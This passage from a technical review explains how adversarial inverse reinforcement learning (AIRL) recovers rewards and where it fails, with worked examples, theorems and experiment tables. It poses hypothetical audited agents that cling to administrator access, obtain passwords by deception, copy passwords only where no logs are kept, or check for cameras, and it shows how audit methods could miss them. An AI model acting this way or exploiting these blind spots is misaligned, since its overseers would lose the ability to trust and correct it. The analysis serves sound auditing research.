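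A real recording has more gaps than the theorem allows for. If the agent does something once in a million steps, a recording of 10,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of containing it. More data helps with these gaps but not with the ambiguity that the theorem describes. For rewards built as weighted sums of fixed features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, once there are enough recorded episodes, doubling their number roughly halves the bound on the squared error in the weights. The bound covers only weights that affect behaviour in the recorded environment. Two sets of weights that produce the same behaviour there can't be distinguished by recording more episodes.

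Some rewards remain uncertain even in states that appear in every recording. Cao and colleagues describe a state that the agent leaves at once and never revisits, as a machine might leave its start-up mode. Adding the same amount to every reward in that state doesn't change what the agent does, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent was rewarded or penalised for being there.

### How means come to look like ends

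Any potential can be used for shaping, but the agent's own value function V is a particularly important choice. The shaped reward is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which averages to the advantage, Q − V. Klassen notes that this choice makes the shaped value zero everywhere, which would make learning easy because the agent would no longer have to look ahead. It also makes the reward hard to interpret. In the S-A-B environment without an entropy bonus, the advantage is −0.9 for choosing b and 0 for everything else. The shaped reward no longer shows the original reward for leaving A, which is the agent's only reason for choosing a.

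A learned reward could lead an auditor to mistake an agent's means for its goal, or the reverse. Suppose a maintenance agent requests administrator access before most repairs. It may want the access only because the repairs require it, but a learned reward that includes the value function can make access look like the goal. A different agent might do repairs only to keep its access, and the learned reward could make repairs look like its goal.

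*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a more harmful version of this confusion, in which the learned reward contains V itself without the subtraction. The rewards in the paper are learned from human choices, not adversarial training, but the ambiguity has the same source. A choice reflects both what someone gets now and what they expect later. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste or be thinking of her health. An assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

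The main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has only a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal. It can then stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by average reward per step. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, an agent that always moves on averages about 1.12, while one that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1, the worst possible result.

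The instrumental goal is nevertheless almost as valuable as the terminal goal, because the agent can move from one to the other in a single step with certainty. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. An agent that receives these values as rewards earns 16.8 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and about 2.1 per step by completing the cycle, so it stays. Even a blend of 87% true reward and 13% value produces this outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst result once M is large enough and ε small enough.

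They then show how an ordinary learning method can produce such a reward. In their model, a person compares two steps from the same state by adding each step's immediate reward to the value of the state where it ends. Because rewards depend only on the state, the immediate rewards are equal and the choice depends only on the difference in value. The standard method assumes that people choose by reward alone, so it treats that difference as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, it learns V up to a constant. Theorem 3 shows that in the three-state example, every policy that is optimal for the learned reward averages −1, for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds a threshold. That threshold is only about 1.08 when ε is 1/15.

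The example depends on an environment where the agent can't visit the highly rewarding state often but can keep visiting a state that has high value and low reward. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in such an environment, the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. Agents trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

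The advantage doesn't have this flaw. In the three-state example, it is 0 for moving on from the instrumental goal and −2.1 for staying, so an agent that maximises it moves on. AIRL's f converges to the advantage, so a policy trained on an exact f would behave properly in the original environment. But approximations are less reliable. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents trained on an approximate advantage did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

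Good behaviour from a retrained policy also wouldn't make f easier to interpret. The advantage is zero at the terminal goal, even though the agent earns all its positive reward there. AIRL's h absorbs V only under certain conditions on the reward and the dynamics. Any part of V that h doesn't absorb stays in g, and an auditor would read it as part of the agent's goal.

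## When AIRL can separate the goal from the shaping

AIRL's h is sure to absorb the value function only if g has no room for it. Fu and colleagues therefore let g depend on the state alone, which changes the split to

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

A g of this kind can't reward an action for where it leads, because it takes neither the action nor the next state as input. Whatever makes one action better than another has to enter through h(s′). If all the conditions hold, g converges to the true reward r plus a constant, and h to the agent's value function V plus a constant. Kang shows that if h = V + c, then g = r + (1 − γ)c. With γ at 0.9, adding 10 to h adds 1 to every value of g, so the differences between states stay the same.

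In the S-A-B environment, the agent earned 1 for leaving A and chose action a, which led to A, about 71% of the time. A state-only g can't assign 0.9 to action a, so the preference for a has to come from the rewards g assigns to A and B. The log odds of choosing a are 0.9 and must equal γ[g(A) − g(B)]. Since γ is 0.9, g(A) is exactly 1 higher than g(B). If the destinations are swapped, a new policy trained on this g still favors going to A.

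But the value of g at S remains unknown, because the agent returns to S every second step whatever it does. That would matter if someone later added an action that let the agent wait at S.

### Linked states

Fu and colleagues rule out cases like this with a condition on the dynamics called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

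In the S-A-B environment, A and B are linked because S leads to both, but S is linked to neither. If the agent could also wait in S, then S would lead to S, A and B, and all three would be linked. How often the agent waits would then show how g(S) compares with g(A) and g(B).

Theorem 5.1 in the paper applies when the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are decomposable. Any state-only reward that explains the agent's policy is then disentangled, meaning that it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics. The proof is short. Two rewards that explain the same policy differ by shaping, so for some potential φ

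r′(s) − r(s) = γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If the dynamics are deterministic, all states reachable from s in one step must therefore have the same potential. The links extend this equality to all states, so φ is constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy as long as the agent can't make episodes longer or shorter.

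Theorem 5.2 is the converse claim that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. The theorem is too strong as stated because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. One such reward, r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, by the 1999 shaping theorem. Theorem 5.2 does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action, like the example in Fu and colleagues' proof. In principle, then, an exact f that takes the next state as an input should transfer to new dynamics as well as g does. The advantage of g is that an auditor can read the goal from it without the value function mixed in.

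### What the guarantee assumes

A further theorem applies these results to AIRL itself. Kang separates its assumptions and shows what goes wrong without them. Together with an assumption about the agent, they are:

1. The agent's true reward depends only on the state. A state-only g can't express a preference for an action as such.
2. Both g and h depend only on the state. If g may also depend on the action, AIRL can fit the agent's behaviour with any h at all, because g makes up the difference.
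3. The dynamics are deterministic. If an action can lead to several states, f varies with the outcome, but the log probability that it should match does not.
4. All states are linked, and the transitions include moves into and out of every state. Without this, parts of g can shift relative to each other.
5. The discriminator is optimal and the imitator matches the agent exactly. Otherwise f partly reflects the state of training.
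6. The agent maximises its discounted return plus an entropy bonus, with the same discount factor that the auditor uses in f.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. A wrong entropy weight only rescales the reward: if the agent's weight is 0.1 and the auditor assumes 1, g comes out ten times too large. A wrong discount factor does more damage. Suppose the agent uses γ₁ and the auditor uses γ₂. Repeating the proof with both factors gives

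g = r + (γ₁/γ₂ − 1)V + constant

If the agent's discount factor is 0.99 and the auditor assumes 0.9, g contains a tenth of the value function. A steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 100 when γ is 0.99, so a tenth of that value is ten times the reward itself. States that are merely useful to the agent would then look like goals. AIRL would still fit the agent's behaviour perfectly, so the error would not show up in the discriminator or the imitator.

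### The 2017 transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested the theory on randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. They then drew new dynamics and trained policies on the two rewards. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the shaped advantage did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

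Two larger tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
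|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the policy to follow the old route, which was now blocked. With the disabled ant, the state-only reward was the only one that produced forward movement. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. GAIL's policy had run almost perfectly on the intact ant but didn't move the disabled one forward at all.

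The successful ant still earned only 41% as much reward as a policy trained on the true reward. The gap could come from errors in the recovered reward or from a failure to find the best policy for it. An auditor without the true reward for comparison would see only an ant crawling forward, and could easily conclude that the recovered reward was correct.

In the two larger tests, g was a linear function of the state, whereas h was a two-layer neural network. A linear g has little capacity to represent a complicated value function, so the success may be partly due to this choice rather than to the theorem alone. An auditor who used a large network for g would lose that protection. The researchers also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, because rewards from the end of training tend to fit only the latest imitator, which makes it hard to train a new policy on them.

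Restricting g to the state may also make the imitation worse, and an exact match is one of the conditions for trusting g. On the standard half-cheetah task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward. One likely reason is that the usual version of this task penalises effort, which depends on the action.

### Which environments reveal a state-only reward

The definition of linked states does not specify whether the agent must be able to choose between them. Cao and colleagues point out that, on some readings, decomposability is not enough. In an environment with only one action, which can lead from any state to any other at random, all the states are linked if chance alone can create a link. But the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour is consistent with every possible reward.

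Their own condition is necessary and sufficient, provided that some state-only reward fits the behaviour. It concerns functions Δ that assign a number to every state so that, in each state, all actions lead to the same average Δ at the next step. The agent's policy determines its reward up to a constant if the only such functions are constant, and leaves the reward ambiguous otherwise.

For example, suppose one action leads to X or Z with even odds and another always leads to Y. If Δ is 0 at X, 1 at Y and 2 at Z, it averages 1 after either action. This choice therefore can't rule out that Δ, even though the three states are linked, but choices elsewhere in the environment might. Kang reaches the same constraint starting from AIRL. He adds that replacing h(s′) with its estimated average, as one variant of AIRL does, lets f match the agent's behaviour under random dynamics but doesn't remove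 this ambiguity.

Dense random dynamics usually satisfy the condition. In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, each state gives three comparisons between actions, so there are 48 comparisons and only 15 differences in Δ to rule out. This may explain why AIRL did well in the first experiment, even though the AIRL theorem assumes deterministic dynamics.

Under deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues' condition reduces to decomposability, with two states linked when different actions lead to them from the same state. Many realistic environments don't meet even this condition. For example, if the state includes a clock, states at noon lead only to states at one minute past, so nothing links the two groups. An auditor can then compare rewards between states at the same time but not between states at different times. The problem is worse if the state contains the agent's full history,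 because each history has only one predecessor, so the only linked histories are those that differ just in their last step.

Cao and colleagues also show how to check whether any state-only reward fits the behaviour. When the dynamics are deterministic and an agent can go only to X or Y from each of two states, a state-only reward implies that it chooses X with the same probability in both. An agent that goes to X 71% of the time from one state and 40% from the other therefore can't have a state-only reward, but AIRL would still return a state-only g for it.

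### A rank condition that does not work

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simpler condition. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the agent moves from each state to each other state in one step, averaged over the actions it takes. They argue that AIRL can recover a disentangled reward if

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent rows. It can never exceed |S| − 1 here, because each row of P sums to one.

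Their argument starts from the same equation as Fu and colleagues' proof, with b for the difference between the recovered reward and the true one:

b(s) = γE[φ(s′) | s, a] − φ(s), for every action a

Averaging over the agent's actions turns this into b = (γP − I)φ. Zhang and colleagues then set b to zero and conclude that φ must be constant when γ is close to 1 and the rank condition holds.

The argument fails because averaging discards the constraint that b must be the same for every action. Any φ satisfies the averaged equation for some b, so the equation doesn't rule out any φ. Setting b to zero amounts to assuming that the recovered reward is already correct. Also, γP − I always has full rank when γ is below 1, so the proposed condition applies only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

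The S-A-B environment shows that the condition isn't sufficient. Its P − I has rank 2, as the condition requires for three states, but g(S) could take any value.

Zhang and colleagues' own three-state example shows that it isn't necessary either. From the middle state, the agent moves to the left end, moves to the right end or stays put, each with probability 1/3. It never leaves either end. The rank of P − I is 1 instead of 2, so they conclude that AIRL can't recover the reward.

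Whether AIRL can separate the goal from the shaping depends on where the probabilities in P come from. Suppose the agent has three actions in the middle state, one for each destination. If it chooses them with equal probability, all three destinations must have the same value. The agent collects an entropy bonus of log 3, or about 1.10, at each step in the middle and none at the ends, so the reward at each end must be about 1.10 higher than in the middle. This determines the reward up to a constant. Now suppose the agent has only one action and the outcome is random. It makes no choices, so we can't infer anything about its reward from its behaviour. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

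Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call the rank condition necessary and sufficient in a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the same averaging step. They prove that the condition holds with high probability in large random environments, and confirm this in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. They infer that AIRL's poor transfer in other studies comes from the reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than AIRL's design. The mathematics of random matrices doesn't support this inference, because a large random environment with only one action would also pass the rank test. The basic random model also lets the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, unlike a maze or a robot's body. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to environments with obstacles, but only when the obstacles affect relatively few states.

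### Better imitation with a worse reward

The experiments in both papers are more useful to an auditor than the rank condition. They compare two algorithms for training the imitator, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SAC adds its own entropy bonus and reuses data from earlier versions of the policy, which makes it efficient. PPO learns only from the current policy's data. On four standard simulated-robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL learned faster and came closer to the expert's performance with SAC than with PPO.

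The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues trained new policies on the recovered rewards in five tests with changed environments, including the shifted maze, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards recovered with SAC led to poor policies, whichever algorithm trained the policies. Rewards recovered with PPO did much better, especially when SAC trained the new policy. In all five tests, that combination performed almost as well as SAC trained on the true reward. They therefore recommend using PPO to recover the reward and SAC to train new policies on it.

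These results also suggest that the retraining algorithm may have caused part of the gap in the original ant experiment. An auditor who retrains with a weak algorithm could reject a good reward.

The reason for SAC's poor rewards is less clear. The first paper derives an extra term in the reward that SAC recovers:

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s) + γαE[log π(a′|s′)]

Here α is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus. The term appears because Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent maximises its return alone, while the reward recovered with SAC must produce the same behaviour when the bonus is added. The recovered reward has to cancel the bonus, so it penalises states that lead to places where the agent chooses randomly. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.2, the reward for a state that leads to a junction with four equally likely exits is about 0.27 lower than for one that leads into a corridor. The size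 of the penalty depends on the agent's policy, and therefore on the original environment. An auditor could mistake the penalty for a dislike of having several options.

The derivation has two weaknesses. With a finite set of actions, a policy can be optimal both with and without the entropy bonus only if all the actions in each state are equally good, so the formula at best indicates the direction of the error. The paper also treats PPO as having no entropy bonus, but AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already includes one. SAC adds a second bonus, which, like the bonus in GAIL, prevents the exact match that the theory requires.

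The follow-up drops this explanation and attributes the problem to variance from reusing old data. Its calculation relies on weights that correct for the difference between old and new policies, which standard SAC doesn't use. The experimental pattern is therefore better supported than either explanation. An auditor who chose the algorithm that imitates best would choose SAC and probably get the worse reward.

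### Goals that depend on actions

Many goals that matter to an auditor concern the agent's actions as well as the states it reaches. An agent may dislike running a safety check, or may want to obtain a password by deception even when it could ask for it. A state-only reward can't express these preferences unless the state records how the agent got there.

econirl's *Identification Boundary*, a documentation page for a software package that infers rewards from choices, reports a test of this case. The true reward depended on the action, and AIRL failed all eight numerical checks. The distance between the recovered policy and the correct one was 0.40, measured as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. For comparison, an agent that runs a safety check 90% of the time is 0.40 away from one that runs it half the time. The documentation explains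 that a state-only g gives every action in a state the same reward, so the fitted policy drifts towards choosing at random. Longer training doesn't help. In the safety-check example, this happens whenever checking and skipping lead to the same next state, because h then can't distinguish the actions either.

This failure is at least visible, since the imitator doesn't match the agent. Letting g depend on the action makes the imitator match, but it hides the problem because g can then contain any amount of shaping.

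Researchers still use AIRL in this form. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides households into clusters and trains AIRL separately on each, with a reward that depends on both the state and the action. The action is the change in a household's consumption between periods. The study uses the recovered rewards to highlight differences between the clusters. Some of those differences may be real, but two clusters with identical preferences could also receive different rewards if training divided f differently for each.

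The standard remedy in economics is to fix the reward of one action in advance. AIRL-Het, a variant of AIRL by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), applies this remedy to people who read fiction or watch series in episodes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how the method assigns a reward of 0 to quitting and sets h to 0 in the permanent state that follows. These fixed values are called anchors.

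The anchors work because they turn the probability of quitting into a measure of value. Quitting is worth exactly 0, so the entropy model gives

V(s) = −log π(quit|s)

Suppose 10% of readers quit after chapter 1 and the other 90% continue. Being at the end of chapter 1 is then worth 2.30. If 5% quit after chapter 2, being at the end of chapter 2 is worth 3.00. With γ at 0.9, the immediate reward for continuing from chapter 1 is log 0.9 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 3.00, or about −0.50. Continuing has a drawback, such as a fee, which readers accept for the sake of later chapters. If 20% quit after chapter 2 instead, the reward is about +0.75, and readers seem to enjoy the next chapter for itself. Without the anchors, an auditor couldn't tell these cases apart.

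Lee and colleagues include the text of each chapter in the state and allow for differences between readers. They use the recovered rewards to predict how readers would respond to new prices. For example, they predict that making weaker episodes free can lead some readers to buy more later.

According to econirl, adversarial training can identify rewards that depend on the action if it uses the anchors. Kang agrees only when the dynamics are deterministic. When they are random, AIRL's f may not match the agent's action probabilities, which the calculation above depends on.

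The anchor must also be correct. If quitting is worth k(s) to the agent, the recovered reward is wrong by γE[k(s′)] − k(s), which is itself a shaping term. Zero is a reasonable guess for the reward a reader gets from closing an app. For an AI agent, the obvious anchor would be an action that ends the task or shuts the agent down. Setting that action's reward to zero in every state assumes that the agent is indifferent to being shut down, which may be what the audit is meant to test.

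## Discriminators that overfit or rely on irrelevant features

AIRL's guarantees assume an optimal discriminator, whose output reflects the true density ratio everywhere. A real discriminator is a neural network trained on limited data, and it can classify that data well for reasons unrelated to the agent's goal. It may memorise the recordings, and it may also rely on a shortcut feature, which is a real difference between the agent's data and the imitator's that is irrelevant to the goal. An auditor needs to distinguish these faults because more recordings of the same kind help with memorisation but not with shortcuts.

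### Memorised recordings

Suppose an auditor has 100 recordings of a robot arm, with joint angles measured to many decimal places. The imitator produces new data in every round and almost never reproduces the recorded values exactly. A large enough network can therefore classify all the training data correctly by outputting D near 1 at the recorded points and near 0 everywhere else.

The true log density ratio might be close to zero everywhere, but the learned reward has a narrow peak at each recorded point. These peaks look like preferences for particular joint angles, but the agent wouldn't repeat those angles if it did the task again. New recordings of the same agent reveal the overfitting, because they miss the peaks and the discriminator classifies them as the imitator's.

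### Why better imitation makes shortcuts matter more

A shortcut feature passes that check, since it appears in new recordings too. Let c stand for the features that matter to the goal and n for those that don't. The log density ratio then splits into two parts:

log[ρ_E(c, n)/ρ_π(c, n)] = log[ρ_E(c)/ρ_π(c)] + log[ρ_E(n|c)/ρ_π(n|c)]

Training the imitator shrinks the part that depends on c alone. It shrinks the other part only if the imitator can control n.

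Take the agent that runs a safety check 90% of the time. Suppose 80% of its data was recorded in daylight, compared with 20% of the imitator's, and that lighting has no effect on checking. As the imitator goes from choosing at random to matching the agent, an ideal discriminator's logit gap between checking and skipping shrinks from 2.20 to 0, as before. But the gap between daylight and darkness stays at 2.77, so by the end of training the reward depends only on lighting.

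A real discriminator network is also likely to shift toward irrelevant features. Once the imitator behaves like the agent, the relevant features no longer help the discriminator reduce its error, so further training can only strengthen its use of irrelevant ones.

AIRL doesn't remove the shortcut. Its f cancels the imitator's action probabilities, but it keeps the term that compares how often the agent and the imitator visit each state. If the state includes the lighting, this term never disappears, and g can absorb it. The error doesn't affect a new policy that can't change the lighting, as long as all episodes have the same length. A policy that could switch on a lamp would be rewarded for doing so, and an auditor might conclude that the agent likes light.

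### Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) demonstrated both faults with simulated robot arms. People controlled the arms remotely to record 100 demonstrations of each task, and the discriminator took camera images as input. The simplest task was to lift a red block. The imitator's score was the number of steps, out of 200, for which the task counted as solved.

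To test for memorisation, the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the task. GAIL's discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. GAIL did much better when the researchers started the imitator's training episodes from those same positions, so that the discriminator could no longer use them to tell the imitator from the expert. The researchers also scored 25 held-out demonstrations. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but was below 0.5 on the held-out ones, even though the same kind of expert had produced both.

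To create a true shortcut, they gave the gripper a different colour in the demonstrations. GAIL's performance fell again.

Their remedy, TRAIL, uses images that should contain no information about the task, by default the first 10 frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything purposeful. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, it must be using something irrelevant, so TRAIL reverses the training objective on them until the discriminator can't tell them apart.

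TRAIL also restarts the imitator's episodes when they seem to be going well, so that successful behaviour stays rare in the imitator's data and the discriminator can keep using success to identify the expert. The table compares TRAIL with a version of GAIL that has the restarts but not the special frames. The scores are approximate and show the best result in the first 12 hours of training. "Altered images" means random changes to the brightness, cropping and rotation of images during training, among other things.

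| Task | GAIL with restarts | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, altered images | 165 | 155 |
| Lift, original images | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks, altered images | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks, original images | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL succeeded only when it also used altered images, so the special frames weren't enough on their own.

An imitator's success is weak evidence about its reward. In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every imitator frame. This reward contains no information about lifting, yet policies trained on it eventually scored about half as much as TRAIL on the simple task. This was probably because every policy's training data included the expert's demonstrations.

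TRAIL relies on the designer to identify data in which only irrelevant features differ. That is reasonable for frames recorded before a robot arm has moved, but riskier in an audit. If an agent begins each task by looking for a camera, the opening frames contain evidence about its goals, and TRAIL would train the discriminator to ignore it. How strongly the reward favours success also depends on when the program cuts episodes short and restarts.

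### Causal invariance

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) looks for shortcuts by comparing data from different settings. If recordings come from two sites and daylight distinguishes the agent from the imitator at only one of them, a discriminator that relies on daylight will be too confident at one site and not confident enough at the other. A feature that reflects the task should work equally well at both.

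Their method multiplies the discriminator's logit by a number w and measures whether changing w from 1 would reduce the classification error in each setting e. The penalty is

λ (∂Lₑ/∂w)², evaluated at w = 1

where Lₑ is the classification error in that setting and λ controls the strength of the penalty. It is zero in every setting only if no setting would benefit from a more or less confident discriminator.

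Ovinnikov and Buhmann first tested the penalty on a navigation task in which the experts took different intermediate stops on the way to the target. They tried four penalty strengths and four numbers of discriminator updates with both GAIL and AIRL. Only 16 of the 32 combinations did better than the same method without the penalty, although they report a consistent benefit. The evidence from simulated walking robots is stronger, since the penalty raised the average score in all 16 comparisons. With GAIL and SAC, for example, the ant's score rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. Many of the other gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

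These scores measure the imitator's performance and don't test the reward directly. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, applied the same principle to the recovered reward. They argue that pooling demonstrations from several experts can introduce each expert's habits into the reward. The penalised rewards gave better results when used to train new policies in environments with altered dynamics.

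The method needs data from settings where the shortcut works better in some than in others. If every recording of the agent comes from daylight and all the imitator's data from darkness, the shortcut works equally well in every setting, so the penalty can't detect it. The 2024 paper also assumes that all the experts share one goal and that the differences between them are incidental. An auditor may be most interested in those differences. If an agent copies passwords only at sites that keep no logs, copying passwords distinguishes it from the imitator at some sites but not others, so the penalty may remove this evidence from the reward.

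### A sensible feature that explains little

An auditor inspecting the reward could notice a preference for daylight and discard it, but a feature that looks relevant can also mislead, as *KlaskTron-IL* showed in November 2026. In this benchmark, each player moves a peg around a board and tries to hit a ball into the other player's goal. The discriminator received the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball, and the players' commands.

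To find out what the discriminator had learned, the researchers took recorded expert moves and varied only the distance between the peg and the ball. The logit fell with every increase in distance, giving a Spearman correlation of −1.0. Staying near the ball makes sense in this game, so an auditor could easily have concluded that the discriminator had recovered the expert's goal.

But Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the values, not their size. Over the whole range of distances, the logit ranged from 0.00 to 0.09 and D from 0.50 to 0.52. Moving the peg from far away to right beside the ball raised the odds that the expert was the source by only about 9%. By comparison, in the safety-check example, checking instead of skipping multiplies the odds by nine when the imitator chooses at random.

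The imitator didn't learn to play well from this reward. It drifted passively towards the centre of the board and scored 0.116 goals per episode, compared with 0.102 for behavioural cloning. It also lost more episodes by moving its peg into its own goal, at a rate of 0.201, against 0.157. These figures come from one trained policy per method, so another training run might give different results.

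*KlaskTron-IL* warns that the discriminator may have distinguished the expert from the imitator by the size of their actions alone. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the researchers let the imitator use up to 1.0, and it used exactly that maximum on 99.65% of steps. This shortcut, rather than the weak signal, may explain the poor play.

The cause of the failure remains unclear because other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with that explanation. A discriminator that relied on action size should have been right almost every time, but this one's accuracy was only 55–60%. Such a discriminator should also have given the expert's slower moves logits well above 0.09. The accuracy may have been low because the program froze the discriminator whenever it identified more than 75% of the imitator's data correctly.

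The preference for staying near the ball was partly real, because the expert's own training reward had included a bonus for it. That bonus faded during training, while the reward for scoring goals remained. An auditor who reported that the expert wanted to be near the ball would have mistaken a means of scoring for the expert's aim.

A sensible feature that is easy to interpret doesn't show that the reward explains the agent's behaviour. The auditor also needs to know how much of the reward's variation on real data comes from that feature, and whether a policy trained on the reward behaves like the agent.

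### Style shortcuts in language models

A discriminator can distinguish two writers by the length, layout and vocabulary of their texts even when they reason equally well. Fanconi and colleagues argue that a discriminator trained with all expert answers as positives and all policy answers as negatives tends to learn style instead of the quality of the reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, therefore also labels policy answers as positive when they reach the expert's final result. The negatives are the remaining policy answers and expert answers with errors inserted.

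The policy's style and most of the expert's style then appear on both sides. For school mathematics, the program inserts errors by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure. For the medical and general questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option.

Fanconi and colleagues tested the labels by training a small model on the mathematics problems. It solved 31% of them without the comparison of final answers and 56% with it. Adding the corrupted answers didn't improve this further, but it did improve the reward. The reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18 with neither addition, 0.47 with the comparison alone and 0.54 with both. Its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

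The main experiments compared R-AIRL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the expert's answers word for word. The reward scored the end of each answer (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Questions and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
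| School mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| General knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| General knowledge, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
| Medicine, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
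| Medicine, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL outperformed fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but that count uses the best of the three rewards in each case. Separately, the sparse reward did worse than fine-tuning in two cases, the interval reward in three and the dense reward in five. Llama3.1-8B did worse with every version of R-AIRL than with fine-tuning on both the general and medical questions. Many of the differences outside mathematics are within the margin of error.

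The dense reward could still locate mistakes. The researchers inserted one error into each of a set of correct math answers and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With Llama3.1-8B, that drop came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, about 54 percentage points above chance. But the errors were swapped operators and altered numbers, much like those the discriminator had seen in training, so it may do worse on other kinds of mistakes.

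R-AIRL reduces the style shortcut by labeling agreement with the expert's final answer as good, whatever the expert's reason for giving it. This assumes part of what the auditor is trying to find out. If an audited model chose its answers to please the user, R-AIRL would still label those answers as good, and the auditor might conclude that the model cared about being correct.

Shortcuts are easier to detect when the discriminator can use only a few named features, but a policy can still exploit them if the reward is frozen. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* used a discriminator with eight features, including length, and found that it associated longer responses with the expert. When the researchers froze the reward and trained a policy on it, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the expert's averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a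 random expert response above a random policy response only about 8% of the time.

Refitting the discriminator during training kept responses near 648 tokens. This solves the problem for the policy, but an auditor still has to choose which version of the reward to interpret. The runaway response length under the frozen discriminator was useful evidence that its reward didn't describe what the expert was doing.

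### How regularisation changes the reward

Engineers usually weaken or smooth an overconfident discriminator. One common method is a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output when its input changes slightly. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that their version of GAIL, which reuses old data, needed this kind of smoothness to learn anything.

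Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues tested the claim more widely in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can amplify its input, worked best overall. Gradient penalties were only slightly worse, but so were ordinary methods such as dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. On the four easiest tasks, the imitator did very well with no explicit regulariser. Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and similar methods also make the network smoother, though less directly.

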